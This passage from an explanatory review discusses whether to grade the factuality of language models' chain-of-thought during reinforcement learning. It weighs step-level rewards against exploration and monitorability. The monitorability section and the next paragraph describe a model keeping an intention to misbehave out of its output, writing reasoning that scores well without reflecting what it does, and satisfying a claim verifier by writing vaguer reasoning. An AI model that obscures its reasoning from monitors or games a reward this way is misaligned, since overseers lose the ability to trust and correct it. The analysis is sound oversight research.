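False steps do more obvious damage in long answers, because the model can copy them straight into the text. Removing material from unreliable steps raised the factuality of the 1,000 rewritten answers by 12 points, so those steps must have supplied many of the unsupported claims. VeriScore both marked the steps and scored the answers, so this test can't distinguish false claims from true ones that are hard to find.

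### The dispute over grading the reasoning

One response is to apply the claim verifier to the chain of thought as well. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding factually supported intermediate steps, and Li and Ng built FSPO for this purpose. Besides the effect on answers, one argument for doing this is that rewarding only the answer keeps teaching the model some of its own false statements. Another is that people who read the reasoning to judge an answer, as a chemist might, can be misled by false statements in it.

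The first objection is that a model needs to be able to make wrong guesses. Atmakuru and Goyal raise it, although their results are among the best arguments for grading. A chain of thought that places Mount Everest in Arizona and then corrects itself is arguably true as a whole, even though one sentence is false. They write that penalising every false statement might suppress the exploration that makes reasoning effective. In their results on TriviaQA, between 27% and 46% of reasoning sentences contained a false fact, so a strict step-level reward would penalise much of what these models write, even when they reach the right answer.

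It is less clear whether wrong guesses help with facts than whether they help with maths. Atmakuru and Goyal say that backtracking has no benefit for recalling knowledge, but their experiment measured how strongly models absorb false statements, not how often they answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues show that related facts help, and their simulated results were slightly better when all the facts were true, which suggests that false ones do not help on average. A verifier could also avoid most of the conflict if it penalised "She died in 1936" but let "Was it 1936?" pass, since the question claims nothing. Much would then depend on whether the verifier can tell a guess from an assertion.

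The second objection is that scoring the reasoning makes it less useful to people who read it to learn about the model rather than the subject. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful behaviour. Rewards for the final output shape the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may reveal things that training teaches the model to keep out of its output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader scores the reasoning too, training rewards the model for writing reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

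The evidence so far is mixed on how easily training damages monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce meaningfully how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. That result concerns reinforcement learning in general, not training in which a grader deliberately scores the reasoning. Graders did see the reasoning by mistake in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability. That OpenAI treated it as an accident implies that the company means to keep graders away from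 the chain of thought. The finding is reassuring about limited, accidental grading, but it is weaker evidence about a reward that scores every sentence throughout a long run.

A claim verifier applies narrower pressure than a general grader because it checks dates and names but not intentions. However, a model can satisfy it by writing fewer checkable claims. FSPO does not penalize vague sentences, and Xu and colleagues' tests of search models suggest that a reward can strip the reasoning of content without making the answers less accurate. This is possible because, as the filler experiment shows, a model can keep much of the benefit of thinking while writing nothing informative. A strict step-level reward might therefore produce reasoning with high factual precision but little content, which would help neither a reader nor a monitor. To detect this, a developer would have to count the true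 claims in the reasoning as well as the false ones, just as with answers.

Calibration-Aware Generation avoids part of the dispute by leaving wrong guesses in the reasoning and labelling them, so the model can still explore and a reader can see which steps to distrust. The first training stage uses the model's own reasoning with labels added, so it puts little pressure on the model to reason differently. The second stage pushes the reasoning towards that of a larger model and could change it more. The labels also repeat VeriScore's mistakes about true claims that are hard to look up.
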